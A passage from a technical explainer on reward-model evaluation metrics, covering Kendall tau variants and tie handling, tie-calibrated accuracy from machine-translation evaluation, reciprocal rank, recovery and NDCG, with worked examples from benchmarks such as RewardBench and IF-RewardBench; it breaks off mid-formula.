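Before *RewardBench*, developers mostly tested reward models on validation sets left over from earlier training data, where annotator disagreement limited accuracy to between 60 and 70%. Several newer datasets had no test set. Lambert and colleagues assembled pairs of responses that people had checked, many with a clear reason for preferring one response, such as a bug in the other's code, and used the pairs to test more than 80 models. Such a pair is much easier to build than a reliable ranking of five responses because it needs only one clear difference.

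With only two responses, Pearson, Spearman and tau are all 1 if the order is right and −1 if it's wrong, so the average of each equals twice the accuracy minus one. The three coefficients can differ only when there are at least three responses.

Adding more rejected responses makes the test harder without requiring a full ranking. Malik and colleagues used one correct response and three incorrect ones for most of *RewardBench 2*, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original benchmark. But the test only checks whether the correct response comes first, so a model that puts it second gets the same score as one that puts it last.

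In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen and colleagues argue that such winner-take-all tests ignore the order below first place, which matters for training. Some reinforcement learning methods sample several responses to a prompt and adjust the policy according to their relative scores. When asked to rank about seven responses per instruction, the best model tested, Gemini-3-Pro, had an average tau-b of 0.609, compared with 0.755 for humans. No dedicated reward model scored above 0.2. Without ties, a tau-b of 0.2 would mean ordering only 60% of pairs correctly.

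Other benchmarks grade the whole ranking as right or wrong. *Cheems* reports the share of prompts on which every pair is in the right order, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) does much the same for sets of three or four research reports. This is a harsh standard for longer rankings. T, with one pair out of ten wrong, would get zero for its prompt, and so would R, with six wrong.

Rankings are also an efficient way to collect comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives speed as the reason for having labellers rank several responses at once. But the pairs from one ranking overlap, so they contain less information than the same number of separate pairs. For a reward model that guesses at random, tau on five responses (ten pairs) has a variance of 1/6, the same as the average of six separate pairs. By this measure, the 36 pairs from nine responses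 are equivalent to about 14 separate pairs.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen and colleagues tested whether the extra responses help to predict policy regret, the gold reward lost by optimising a policy against the reward model instead of the gold standard. For best-of-n, accuracy on one pair per prompt had a Spearman correlation of 0.635 with their measure of regret. Accuracy over all ten pairs from five responses had a correlation of 0.656, and it varied less when they resampled the responses. The improvement is small, and the longer rankings also used more data. Tau on five responses had a correlation of 0.665. By the identity, this should have equalled the correlation for accuracy, but the difference is well within the variation between samples, and they used tau-b to handle occasional ties.

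Pairwise votes can be hard to turn into full rankings. Yang and colleagues started with about 94,000 human comparisons of answers to questions about videos. The combined preferences contained cycles, and removing them required discarding about 22% of the links between responses.

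## How ties are handled

None of the rankings in the running example has ties, but test data contain many. Two responses can be tied in the gold scores, in the reward model's scores or in both, and the usual coefficients treat these cases differently. In a comparison of 18 automatic scorers of translations, Deutsch and colleagues found that changing the rule for ties moved one scorer from first place to fifteenth.

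### Three kinds of tied pairs

Gold ties occur when the gold standard cannot distinguish two responses. A program that checks answers gives every correct one the same mark, and a five-point scale has only five values. Error counts also produce ties. In the data that Deutsch and colleagues used, expert translators marked the errors in each translation, and the errors added up to a score. For English to German, 53% of the pairs of translations of the same text were tied, and in about three quarters of those ties neither translation had any errors. Ties of this kind will become more common as translation systems improve.

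Ties in the reward model's scores come mostly from coarse scales. On the same German translations, two scorers that output decimal numbers tied about 1% of pairs, while GPT-4, prompted to give a quality score, tied 70%. When Malik and colleagues asked language models to rate responses from 1 to 10, the models often gave several of the four responses to a prompt the same rating. Rounding can produce ties even in an ordinary reward model. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so scores of 20.01 and 20.05 both become 20.

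A pair can also be tied in both rankings, for example when the two responses are identical or when a judge correctly treats two good answers as equal.

Let N₊ and N₋ be the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, as before. Let t_gold be the number of pairs tied only in the gold scores, t_model the number tied only in the reward model's scores, and t_both the number tied in both. These five numbers add up to N, the total number of pairs.

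### Deriving tau-b

Kendall's original coefficient, (N₊ − N₋)/N, is called tau-a to distinguish it from later versions. Tied pairs add nothing to the numerator but still count in the denominator, so when there are ties, tau-a stays below 1 even if the two lists of scores are identical. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a way to rank language models from repeated trials, warns that tau-a may understate agreement for this reason.

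Kendall's 1945 correction for ties is now known as tau-b. One way to derive it is to apply Pearson's formula to pairs of responses. For each pair, let g be 1 if the gold standard ranks the first response higher, −1 if it ranks the second higher, and 0 if they are tied. Define m in the same way for the reward model. The product gm is 1 for a concordant pair, −1 for a discordant pair and 0 for any tie, so the products sum to N₊ − N₋. If we count each pair in both directions, g and m both average zero, so there are no means to subtract. Pearson's formula then divides the sum of products by √(Σg² · Σm²).

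Σg² is the number of pairs that the gold standard orders, N₊ + N₋ + t_model. Σm² is the number that the reward model orders, N₊ + N₋ + t_gold. This gives

τ_b = (N₊ − N₋) / √[(N₊ + N₋ + t_gold)(N₊ + N₋ + t_model)].

Without ties, both brackets equal N and tau-b is the same as tau-a.

The formula combines two simpler ratios. One divides N₊ − N₋ by the number of pairs the gold standard orders, and the other divides it by the number the reward model orders. Each is a version of a coefficient called Somers' D. When both are positive, tau-b is their geometric mean, the square root of their product. Tau-b is 1 only if both ratios are 1, which requires the reward model to order exactly the pairs that the gold standard orders, and to order them all correctly.

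*Don't Pass@k* instead writes the denominator as √[(N − n₁)(N − n₂)], where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pairs tied in each ranking, including pairs tied in both. *GenRubric* (2026), which compares automatically written grading criteria with those of experts, counts only pairs tied in exactly one ranking, as in the formula above. Both versions give the same value, but using the tie counts from one in the formula of the other gives a wrong result.

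Papers often report "Kendall's tau" without naming the version. If the value comes from `kendalltau`, a function in the Python library SciPy, it is probably tau-b, since the function corrects for ties, according to the *Rank Sensitivity* page of evaluma's software documentation.

### A coarse scorer

Suppose a sixth model, K, scores responses A to E from the running example as 4, 4, 3, 3 and 1. It ties A with B and C with D. The gold ranking has no ties, and the other eight pairs are concordant.

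| Measure | Calculation | Value for K |
|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | 8/10 | 0.80 |
| Tau-b | 8/√(8 × 10) | 0.89 |
| Goodman-Kruskal gamma | 8/8 | 1 |
| Accuracy with half credit for ties | (8 + 1)/10 | 90% |
| Spearman with average ranks | 9/√(9 × 10) | 0.95 |

Goodman-Kruskal gamma is (N₊ − N₋)/(N₊ + N₋), which leaves out every tied pair. K has a gamma of 1 because it reverses no pairs. A model that scored the first four responses 1 and E 0 would also have a gamma of 1, although it would not separate the first four. Its tau-b would be 0.63 and its tau-a 0.4.

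Tau-b is below 1 for K because K ties two of the ten pairs that the gold standard orders. K orders the other eight correctly, so the two ratios are 8/8 = 1 and 8/10 = 0.8, and their geometric mean is 0.89. If there are no gold ties and no reversed pairs, tau-b is the square root of the share of pairs that the model orders. A judge that tied two thirds of the pairs, about the rate Landesberg reports, would get at most 0.58.

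The coefficients also differ in how much a tie lowers the score compared with a mistake. In a perfect ranking of five responses, reversing one pair of neighbours lowers either version of tau by 0.2. Tying the pair lowers tau-a by 0.1 and tau-b by only about 0.05. Guessing the pair's order at random lowers both by 0.1 on average. When a judge can't separate two responses, tying them therefore gives a higher tau-b on average than guessing.

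Tau-b can favour coarse scales even when the model could have ordered the tied pairs slightly better than chance. Suppose a model orders 60% of pairs correctly, for a tau-b of 0.2. If it instead tied the half where its confidence was lowest and ordered 65% of the rest correctly, its tau-b would rise slightly to 0.21, while its tau-a would fall from 0.2 to 0.15.

### Average ranks and the top pick

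Spearman's coefficient gives tied responses the average of the ranks they share. A and B share first and second place in K's ranking, so each gets 1.5. C and D each get 3.5, and E gets 5. Averaging doesn't change the sum of the ranks, so their mean is still 3. Pearson's formula applied to these ranks gives 0.95.

Some software instead breaks ties by the order in which responses appear in the file. If the file listed the responses from best to worst, K would get ranks of 1 to 5 and a perfect Spearman coefficient. Shuffling the responses first prevents this.

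The same problem is more serious for measures that depend only on the model's top pick. Reciprocal rank is one divided by the gold rank of the response that the reward model scores highest. K scores A and B equally, so its reciprocal rank could be 1 if A counts as its pick, 0.5 if B does, or 0.75 if the two values are averaged, which is the expected value of a random choice. For a judge that gave all five responses the same score, the three values would be 1, 0.2 and 0.46. Resolving ties in the model's favour would therefore give a perfect result to a judge that doesn't distinguish between the responses. Code that takes the first of the highest scores has the same effect whenever the best response comes first in the file.

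Averaging is the fairest rule if the developer would choose among the tied responses at random. For prompts with four responses in *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues give a judge 0.5 points if the correct response ties for first with one other, 0.33 if it ties with two and 0.25 if all four tie. *GenRubric* is stricter and requires every response with the top score to be among the experts' top choices. K would fail because B is among its top-scoring responses.

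Gold ties for first place need separate treatment. If A and B had both scored 10 on the gold scale, picking either should count as rank 1. Using their average rank of 1.5 would give a reciprocal rank of only 0.67, even though the model made no mistake. The *GenRubric* rule handles this case correctly because it accepts any of the gold winners.

### When the gold scale has two levels

Ties in the gold ranking limit the maximum tau-b an ordinary reward model can reach. Suppose a program marks 32 responses to a mathematics problem right or wrong, as in the tests by Frick and colleagues, and 16 are right. There are 496 pairs, but only the 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of one right and one wrong response have a gold order. A reward model with decimal scores orders all 496. Even if it puts every right response above every wrong one, its tau-b is only √(256/496), or 0.72. If just four responses are right,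 the maximum is 0.48. Spearman is also limited, with maximums of 0.87 and 0.57 in these two cases.

A judge that only labels responses right or wrong can get a higher tau-b than the error-free reward model, even if it mislabels two of the 16 right responses and two of the 16 wrong ones. It has 14 × 14 = 196 concordant pairs and 2 × 2 = 4 discordant ones. The judge and the gold standard each order 256 pairs, so the judge's tau-b is (196 − 4)/256 = 0.75. It scores higher only because its scale has the same number of levels as the gold scale.

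This makes low tau-b values hard to interpret. In *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) evaluated a reward model that predicts how well different wordings of a prompt will work for a given query. On mathematics problems, its tau-b was 0.06, compared with 0.04 for a baseline. If nine in ten of the outcomes were correct, the maximum tau-b for a model with no tied scores would be about 0.42. Ties could then explain some of the low value, but far from all of it.

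When gold scores have only two levels, it is better to measure accuracy only on pairs that the gold standard orders. If a tie in the model's scores on such a pair gets half credit, the reward model above gets 100% and the judge with four mistakes gets 87.5%. Doubling this accuracy and subtracting one gives Somers' D. WMT, the annual machine translation conference, used the same formula to evaluate translation metrics from 2014 to 2016.

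Ignoring gold ties is reasonable only if the gold scale is too coarse to separate the tied responses. For example, if the scale records only correctness, two correct proofs tie, and a reward model should not be penalized for preferring the more elegant one. If two responses are equally good, a strong preference for either is an error, and a measure that skips tied pairs does not count it.

### Credit for predicting a tie

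Deutsch and colleagues argue that ties between translations now mostly reflect equal quality. WMT used to rely on ratings from crowdworkers, which were so noisy that a small difference or a tie meant little. Since 2020 it has used experts' error counts, which are more reliable. They therefore want a scorer to get credit for correctly predicting a tie, which no existing version of tau provides.

In one example, six items have gold scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. The first scorer gives them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which keeps the first four items tied and gets only the last pair wrong. The second scorer gives them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which breaks the tie among the first four items and so gets six of the 15 pairs wrong.

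| Measure | One wrong pair | Six wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Tau-b | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Gamma | 0.78 | 1 |
| Accuracy with credit for ties | 93% | 60% |

Tau-b is nearly the same for the two scorers because its formula omits t_both. The first scorer's six correct ties are not counted, which leaves eight concordant pairs and one discordant pair, so its tau-b is 7/9, or 0.78. The second scorer has nine concordant pairs and six pairs tied only in the gold scores, so its tau-b is 9/√(15 × 9), or 0.77.

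The accuracy in the last row is their proposal. A pair counts as correct if it is concordant or tied on both sides:

accuracy = (N₊ + t_both)/N.

A pair tied in only one of the two rankings counts as an error, just like a reversed pair. K would get 80%, since the gold standard orders both of the pairs that K ties. Half-credit scoring, by contrast, gives half a point to every tied pair, so it doesn't distinguish correct ties from mistaken ones.

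*One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) applies the same rule outside translation, to compare a language model's ranking of possible answers with the ranking from human votes. It calls the result a version of Kendall's tau, but unlike tau, the score runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't average zero for random orderings.

WMT's older rules penalized ties more heavily. From 2010 to 2012 and from 2017 to 2020, WMT ignored pairs with a gold tie and counted a tie by the scorer as a reversal. Under this rule, the prompted GPT-4 scorer fell from first place to fifteenth. MaTESe, a scorer that predicts individual errors and ties 72% of the German pairs, had a coefficient of −0.46. Breaking its ties at random would have raised this to about 0.15, because about half of the tied pairs would have become concordant and the rest would still have counted as reversals. Since a developer could raise the coefficient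 by adding random noise to the scores, it is a poor guide to quality under this rule.

### Prompts with no coefficient

If a reward model gives every response to a prompt the same score, it orders no pairs, so tau-b becomes 0/0. Pearson and Spearman are also undefined because the scores have no spread. All three are undefined if the gold scores are all equal, too. Software typically returns "not a number" in these cases, and people usually leave the prompt out of the average.

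If the gold scores for a prompt are constant, the prompt is excluded for every reward model, so the comparison stays fair. But a prompt is excluded for only one reward model if that model gives all the responses the same score. The responses to such prompts are likely to be hard to tell apart, so the model is likely to be evaluated without its hardest prompts.

Deutsch and colleagues show how a developer could exploit this. They took Metric-X, one of the best translation scorers, divided its range into equal intervals and replaced each score with the number of its interval. With few intervals, all the translations of many texts got the same score, so those texts dropped out. The average tau-b on the remaining texts was much higher, even though the new scores contained less information.

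It also happens without intent to cheat. In the 2022 WMT data for English to German, MaTESe had an average tau-b of 0.281 and Metric-X had 0.270. But MaTESe's average covered only 773 texts, compared with 1,133 for Metric-X. On the same 773 texts, Metric-X scored 0.296.

Counting an undefined coefficient as zero removes the incentive to skip prompts, but it also penalises a judge for tying responses that are equally or nearly equally good. Comparing models only on the prompts where all of them have a coefficient is fair but still discards hard prompts. Accuracy with credit for ties is always defined, so it avoids the problem.

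### Tie calibration

Giving credit for ties creates a new unfairness, because a reward model with decimal scores almost never produces an exact tie and so would get nearly every gold tie wrong. Deutsch and colleagues address this with tie calibration, which treats two responses as tied if their scores differ by less than a threshold ε. The procedure tries the score differences in the test data as values of ε and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy.

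Suppose a reward model gives two correct responses 5.2 and 4.9, and two incorrect ones 3.0 and 1.0. Without a threshold, it gets four of the six pairs right, or 67%, because it misses both gold ties. A threshold of 0.5 ties the two correct responses and raises accuracy to 83%. A threshold just above 2.0 would also tie the two incorrect responses, but it would tie 4.9 with 3.0 too, so accuracy would stay at 83%. The real procedure uses one threshold for the whole dataset.

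For a reward model trained on preference pairs, a score gap of 0.2 corresponds to a predicted preference of 55%, so setting ε to 0.2 treats any pair closer than 55 to 45 as a tie. The undetermined constant for each prompt cancels in the difference, so it has no effect.

The procedure has several weaknesses, most of which Deutsch and colleagues point out. It assumes that a given gap in scores means the same everywhere on the scale. It can also produce inconsistent ties. For example, with scores of 1, 2 and 3 and a threshold of 1.5, the first two responses are tied and so are the last two, but the first and third are not. The procedure also chooses ε on the same data it uses for the grade. When Deutsch and colleagues used a different year's data to choose ε for the scorer BLEURT-20, its accuracy for English to German changed by a relative 2% or so. For Chinese to English, the threshold didn't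 transfer between years, probably because 23% of pairs were tied in one year and 41% in the other.

Calibration is also safe only with a measure that counts a mistaken tie as an error. Gamma ignores ties, so calibration could remove discordant pairs from the score by turning them into ties.

The resulting accuracies are hard to interpret without a baseline. A scorer that ties every pair gets all the gold ties right, which gave it 53.4% accuracy on the 2022 German data, compared with 60.5% for the best scorer. Calibration can always choose a threshold large enough to tie every pair, so no scorer can fall below this baseline, and a very poor one ends up close to it. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs with and without a gold tie would reveal differences that a single figure doesn't show. On the German data, for example, the scorer COMET-22 was better at recognising ties than at ordering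 untied pairs.

### Later objections

*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) criticizes accuracy with tie calibration, which Deutsch helped introduce two years earlier in *Ties Matter*. The paper objects that, like Kendall's tau, this measure counts a tiny difference in gold scores as much as a huge one.

Part of their evidence comes from "sentinel" scorers, which Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) introduced to test WMT's grading methods. These scorers lack information that a good scorer needs. One is given only the translation, so it can judge how well the translation reads but not whether it is faithful to the original. It still came 6th of 26 on tie-calibrated accuracy in the 2024 English-to-German data. Dilanni and Deutsch also graded two extra rounds of human annotation as if they were automatic scorers. These came only 5th and 8th on the 2023 data, although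 one would expect people to agree with other people better than software does.

To find out why, they built artificial scorers that each detected one type of translation error perfectly. A scorer's tie-calibrated accuracy correlated more strongly with the number of errors of its type (Spearman 0.66) than with how serious they were (0.30). Frequent small errors change the order of many pairs, so a scorer that catches them does well even if it misses the rare serious ones.

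Their alternative takes the difference in score between each pair of translations of the same text, then computes a single Pearson correlation over the differences from all texts. With this method, the sentinel fell to 16th, and the two rounds of human annotation rose to first and second. For reward models, it would remove each prompt's undetermined constant but keep the size of the gaps between scores. As with any Pearson correlation, one extreme score can distort the result.

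The human annotations are the stronger evidence here. The sentinel also ranked 10th and 11th on two ordinary versions of Pearson, which take gap sizes into account, so treating all gaps equally can't fully explain its high rank. Dilanni and Deutsch acknowledge that nobody knows the true ranking of the scorers.

WMT has mostly kept the 2023 proposal. It used tie-calibrated accuracy for individual translations in 2024 and 2025, and dropped Pearson correlation in 2024. For whole translation systems, whose average scores are rarely tied, it adopted soft pairwise accuracy, which Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) proposed. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) explains that this method replaces the yes-or-no verdict on each pair with a continuous measure based on statistical significance, so a near-tie no longer counts as fully right or fully wrong. For 2026, WMT (2026) lists detecting errors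 and marking where they occur in the text as its first evaluation task.

### Pairs without a gold order

In some gold standards, some pairs of responses are neither ranked nor tied. About half the pairs in *IF-RewardBench*, by Wen and colleagues, are like this, because one response ranks above another only if it meets every requirement the other meets and at least one more.

An unordered pair differs from a tie. Suppose response X meets only requirement 1, Y meets only requirement 2, and Z meets requirements 1 and 3. Z is better than X, but Y is unordered relative to both. If unordered meant equal, X and Z would both equal Y, so they would have to equal each other. No list of gold scores can represent this exactly, so a standard tau-b function, which takes two lists of scores, can't handle it directly.

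One solution is to leave out the unordered pairs, so a reward model that orders all the remaining pairs correctly gets 1. Another is to treat them as gold ties. If the gold ranking orders 11 of the 21 pairs among seven responses, a reward model with decimal scores that orders those 11 correctly would get only √(11/21), or 0.72, because it would also order the other ten.

Wen and colleagues report tau-b between a judge's scores and the gold preferences, but their paper doesn't specify which treatment of ties they used. They explain in the documentation that their released data contain only the ordered pairs, which fits the first treatment more naturally but doesn't confirm that they used it.

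The benchmark's main results come from two different tasks. Gemini-3-Pro (0.609) and the human annotators (0.755) had a checklist of requirements and decided whether a response met each one, and their score for the response was the share of requirements met. The dedicated reward models, which all got less than 0.2, had to judge each response as a whole. On this harder task, the best general language model, Gemini-3-Flash, got 0.513 and the best dedicated reward model got 0.133. That gap is still large, but part of the difference between reward models and humans in the main results comes from the checklist.

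The uncertainty about unordered pairs matters little for the reward models. The best one, with a tau-b of 0.133, did only slightly better than guessing. It got about 57% of the ordered pairs right if the benchmark leaves unordered pairs out, or about 59% if it counts them as ties.

The reward model did much worse than guessing, with a tau-b of −0.489, on instructions where the user's request conflicts with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the language model). The system prompt should take priority, but the reward model tended to prefer responses that obeyed the user.

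Wen and colleagues also tested whether the benchmark predicts success at best-of-8 sampling. They collected 300 new instructions from a chat service, generated eight responses to each and had annotators check the responses against checklists. Fifteen judges, including three dedicated reward models, then picked the best response to each instruction. If a judge tied several responses for first place, its score was the average quality of those responses. When judges evaluated each response as a whole, the best judge's picks met 85.7% of the requirements on average, and the worst judge's met 79.6%.

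*IF-RewardBench* compares benchmarks using Somers' D and finds that it predicts best-of-8 results better than three older benchmarks do. In the published results for judging whole responses, it puts 96 of the 105 pairs of judges in the same order as best-of-8 does, compared with 83 to 85 for the older benchmarks. The advantage may come partly from the method, since the best-of-8 test graded responses with the same kind of checklist as *IF-RewardBench*. With only 300 instructions and such small differences between judges, some of the order is probably also due to chance.

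### Several correct answers in RewardBench 2

The Ties domain of *RewardBench 2* has 102 prompts with several correct responses each. One is a request for a colour of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers and any number of incorrect ones. A good reward model should score all the correct answers similarly and well above the incorrect ones.

Malik and colleagues combine two tests in a weighted score. The first checks whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one. The second checks whether the margin between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one is larger than the spread of scores among the correct answers. For example, suppose a reward model scores the correct answers red, green and blue at 5.0, 4.6 and 4.1, and its highest score for an incorrect answer is 3.5. It passes the first test because 4.1 is above 3.5, but fails the second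 because the margin of 0.6 is smaller than the spread of 0.9.

Like tie calibration, this doesn't require exact ties, but it also doesn't require a common threshold. If a reward model passes the second test, some threshold for that prompt would tie all the correct answers with one another and none of them with an incorrect answer. Adding a constant to the scores or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't affect either test. A judge that gives every answer the same score fails both.

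An arbitrary preference among correct answers can have large effects in reinforcement learning. The best policy under the usual objective weights each response by exp(r/β), so with β = 0.1, red's 0.9-point lead over blue would multiply the ratio of their probabilities by about 8,000 compared with before training. The policy would almost stop answering "blue", even though that answer is also correct.

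Scores on the Ties domain depend heavily on the language model that a reward model is built on. Among the reward models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that Malik and colleagues trained on the same combined preference data, scores ranged from 54.1 for one built on base Llama to 87.6 for one built on instruction-tuned Qwen. The benchmark's overall score is a simple average over six domains, so the 102 Ties prompts count as much as the 495 prompts in the largest domain.

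## Mean reciprocal rank and other measures of the top choice

Best-of-n sampling keeps only the response that the reward model ranks first for each prompt. Mistakes further down the ranking don't change which response is kept, but they still affect the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall coefficients. Mean reciprocal rank depends only on the response that the reward model ranks first. Several related measures also give most or all of their weight to the top of the ranking.

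### From search results to reward models

Mean reciprocal rank comes from research on search and question answering. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used it in 1999 at TREC-8, its eighth Text REtrieval Conference. NIST's *Overview* of the question-answering track describes the track as the first large-scale evaluation of systems that answer questions on any subject. Researchers who use the measure usually cite Ellen Voorhees's report on the track, published in the proceedings, *The Eighth Text REtrieval Conference (TREC 8)*.

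Each system returned up to five ranked answers to a question. Its score for the question was one divided by the position of the first correct answer, or zero if all five were wrong, so a correct answer in third place scored 1/3. The system's overall grade was the average of its question scores. NIST's *Reciprocal Rank*, a slide from the conference, lists these drawbacks: a question has only six possible scores, and a system gets no credit for finding several correct answers or for detecting that it doesn't have the answer.

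Applying this directly to a reward model would mean treating the gold-best response as the correct answer and taking one over its position in the reward model's ranking. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen and colleagues do the opposite and take one over the gold rank of the reward model's pick. They note that readers may expect the other version, and explain that theirs is closer to a best-of-n measure. A suitable name for the search-engine version is reverse reciprocal rank. The five models in the running example get these values:

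| Model | Pick | Reciprocal rank | Model's rank for A | Reverse reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | B | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| L | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P | B | 1/2 | 4 | 1/4 |
| Q | C | 1/3 | 3 | 1/3 |

The versions differ only for P. It ranks B, the second-best response, first, which gives a reciprocal rank of 1/2, but it ranks A, the best, fourth, which gives a reverse reciprocal rank of 1/4. Best-of-n would return B however far below B P ranked A, so 1/2 is the relevant number for best-of-n. The 1/4 would matter to a person reading the responses in P's order to find the best one. The reverse reciprocal rank can also be the higher of the two. A model that ranked E first and A second would have a reciprocal rank of 1/5 and a reverse reciprocal rank of 1/2, although best-of-n would return the worst response.

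R gets a perfect score even though it reverses the other four responses. The score is correct for these five responses, but it depends on A being among them. If the language model had produced only B, C, D and E, R would have picked E.

Like the correlation coefficients, mean reciprocal rank is used to evaluate whole reward models. Wen and colleagues take the reward model with the highest accuracy and look up the rank of the policy optimised against it.

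### A score of 0.5 is close to chance

A reward model that guesses is equally likely to pick a response of any gold rank. With five responses, its expected reciprocal rank is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)/5 = 0.457.

The reverse version has the same chance level, because a random ranking is equally likely to put the gold-best response in any position. A mean reciprocal rank of 0.5 is only slightly better than guessing, since it covers about 8% of the distance from the chance level of 0.457 to a perfect score of 1. The lowest possible score is 0.2.

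The chance level also depends on the number of responses. It is 0.75 with two responses, 0.52 with four, 0.29 with ten and 0.13 with 32, so a score of 0.5 is poor on a test with four responses per prompt and very good on one with 32. Subtracting the chance level from the score and dividing the result by one minus the chance level gives 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model, whatever the number of responses.

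Mean reciprocal rank is noisy on small tests. If a model ranks five responses at random, its reciprocal rank has a standard deviation of 0.29 on one prompt and 0.029 when averaged over 100 prompts. The average over 100 prompts would reach 0.5 about 7% of the time.

The average also hides how the errors are distributed. With five responses per prompt, one reward model could get 0.5 by picking the second-best response every time, and another by picking the best response on 37.5% of prompts and the worst on the rest. Most developers would prefer the first model.

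Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the reward model's pick is the gold-best response. It is simpler than reciprocal rank but gives no credit for near misses. Guessing among n responses gives 1/n. *RewardBench 2* uses top-1 accuracy for most of its prompts.

Mean reciprocal rank is largely top-1 accuracy with some partial credit. If there are five responses per prompt and the top-1 accuracy is p, each prompt where the top choice is wrong has a reciprocal rank between 1/5 and 1/2, so the mean reciprocal rank is between p + (1 − p)/5 and p + (1 − p)/2. With a top-1 accuracy of 60%, it is between 0.68 and 0.80.

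### The dispute over averaging

Picking the second-best response instead of the best lowers the reciprocal rank by 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, but picking the fifth-best instead of the fourth-best lowers it by only 1/4 − 1/5 = 0.05. Researchers in information retrieval, the field that studies search, disagree about whether it makes sense to average numbers with such uneven steps.

Fuhr (2017), in *Some Common Mistakes In IR Evaluation, And How They Can Be Avoided*, tells researchers not to compute mean reciprocal rank. In one of his examples, a search system returns the first relevant result at ranks 1, 2 and 4 on three queries, while another returns it at rank 2 every time. The second system has the better average rank (2 versus 2.33), but the first has the better mean reciprocal rank (0.58 versus 0.5).

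Fuhr's argument relies on the psychologist S. S. Stevens's 1946 classification of scales. On an ordinal scale, the numbers show only the order of things, so a median makes sense but a mean doesn't. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences stand for equal amounts, so a mean makes sense too. Reciprocal rank drops by 0.5 between rank 1 and rank 2, and by the same amount between rank 2 and finding nothing. Fuhr concludes that the scale is only ordinal and recommends averaging the ranks themselves. He argues that ranks measure effort, since reading four results takes four times as much work as reading one.

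Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, replies that the values on an interval scale don't have to be evenly spaced. He compares search results to four grades of professor who earn $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. Their average salary is meaningful despite the uneven steps, although an "average professor" is not. Likewise, if a search company found that users would pay one cent for a search with the correct answer first, half a cent if it came second and a third of a cent if it came third, mean reciprocal rank would be the average income per search. Moffat adds that averaging plain ranks treats a drop from rank 99 to rank 100 as just as bad for the user as a drop from 1 to 2, which seems unlikely. He also cites Tetsuya Sakai, who replied to Fuhr in 2020 by asking why users couldn't consider the two steps in Fuhr's objection equally important.

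Fuhr, Marco Ferrante and Nicola Ferro had proposed a repair in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), which replaces each measure's possible values with evenly spaced ones. Moffat points out that for reciprocal rank, this amounts to using the plain rank again. The three researchers replied in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (2022), arguing that an interval scale must be based on equally spaced objects in the real world. They also want conclusions to stay true under every rescaling that the type of scale permits. If only the order of the ranks is real, the scale permits changes in spacing, and Fuhr's example shows that such changes can change which system wins.

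The disagreement has affected how reviewers read conference papers, and perhaps which papers conferences accept. *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data* (Moffat, 2023) reports that the chairs of ECIR 2023, a European search conference, asked senior reviewers to check papers against guidelines that questioned averaging reciprocal ranks. Moffat also asked Ferro about the professors, and Ferro confirmed that he considered it inappropriate to compute their average salary if those four salaries were the only ones available.

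This shows that the demand for even spacing is too strict. A university can multiply the average salary by the number of professors to get its payroll, and the result is correct whether or not anyone earns $800. But Moffat's defence holds only if someone gives a reason why second place is worth half as much as first. In search, a reason is easy to imagine because people lose patience as they read down a list. Nobody reads down the gold ranking of a reward model's responses, so neither Moffat's values for each rank nor Fuhr's measure of effort applies. The quality of the response that the reward model picked matters instead.

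In the running example, B is three gold points worse than A, and E is three points worse than D, but reciprocal rank falls ten times as much from A to B as from D to E. More generally, if the gold scores of five responses follow a bell curve, the top two and the bottom two are equally far apart on average.

To adapt Fuhr's example in the same way, suppose one reward model picks the responses ranked 1, 2 and 4 on three prompts, and another always picks the one ranked 2. With the gold scores from the running example, their picks average 7.33 and 7, so the first model is better, in agreement with mean reciprocal rank. If D had a gold score of 3 instead of 5, the averages would be 6.67 and 7, and the second model would be better, in agreement with the average rank. The gold rankings are identical in both cases, so no measure based on ranks alone can order the two models correctly in both.

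If only a gold ranking is available, a safe alternative is to report how often the reward model picks the best response, the second-best and so on, because both sides accept such counts.

### Recovery

When gold scores are available, recovery measures how much of the possible improvement the reward model's pick achieves:

recovery = (gold score of the pick − average gold score) / (best gold score − average gold score).

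Wen and colleagues use this measure for prompts with five responses and call it Bo5, for best-of-5. In the running example, the average gold score is 6 and the best is 10. T and P pick B, which scores 7, and recover (7 − 6)/(10 − 6) = 0.25 of the possible gain. L and R recover all of it. Q picks C, which has an average score, so it recovers none.

Guessing also gives zero on average, for any number of responses, and a negative value means the pick is worse than average. Recovery doesn't change if a constant is added to the gold scores or they are multiplied by a positive number. It is therefore suitable when the gold scores come from another reward model, whose scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt.

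Recovery's weakness is that it depends on the other responses, including ones that no sensible reward model would pick. Adding the gibberish response F, with its gold score of −24, lowers the average from 6 to 1. Q still picks C, but its recovery rises from zero to (6 − 1)/(10 − 1) = 0.56, while its reciprocal rank stays at 1/3. The scale is also lopsided, because recovery can't exceed 1 but has no fixed minimum. A model that picked F would get −2.8, enough to cancel out perfect picks on almost three other prompts.

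### Normalised discounted cumulative gain

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) takes the whole ranking into account but gives more weight to the top. Kalervo Järvelin and Jaana Kekäläinen described it in 2002 for search results. Each response has a gain, which is higher for better responses, and a discount that grows with its position in the reward model's ranking. If response i has gain gᵢ and the reward model ranks it in position dᵢ, with 1 at the top, then

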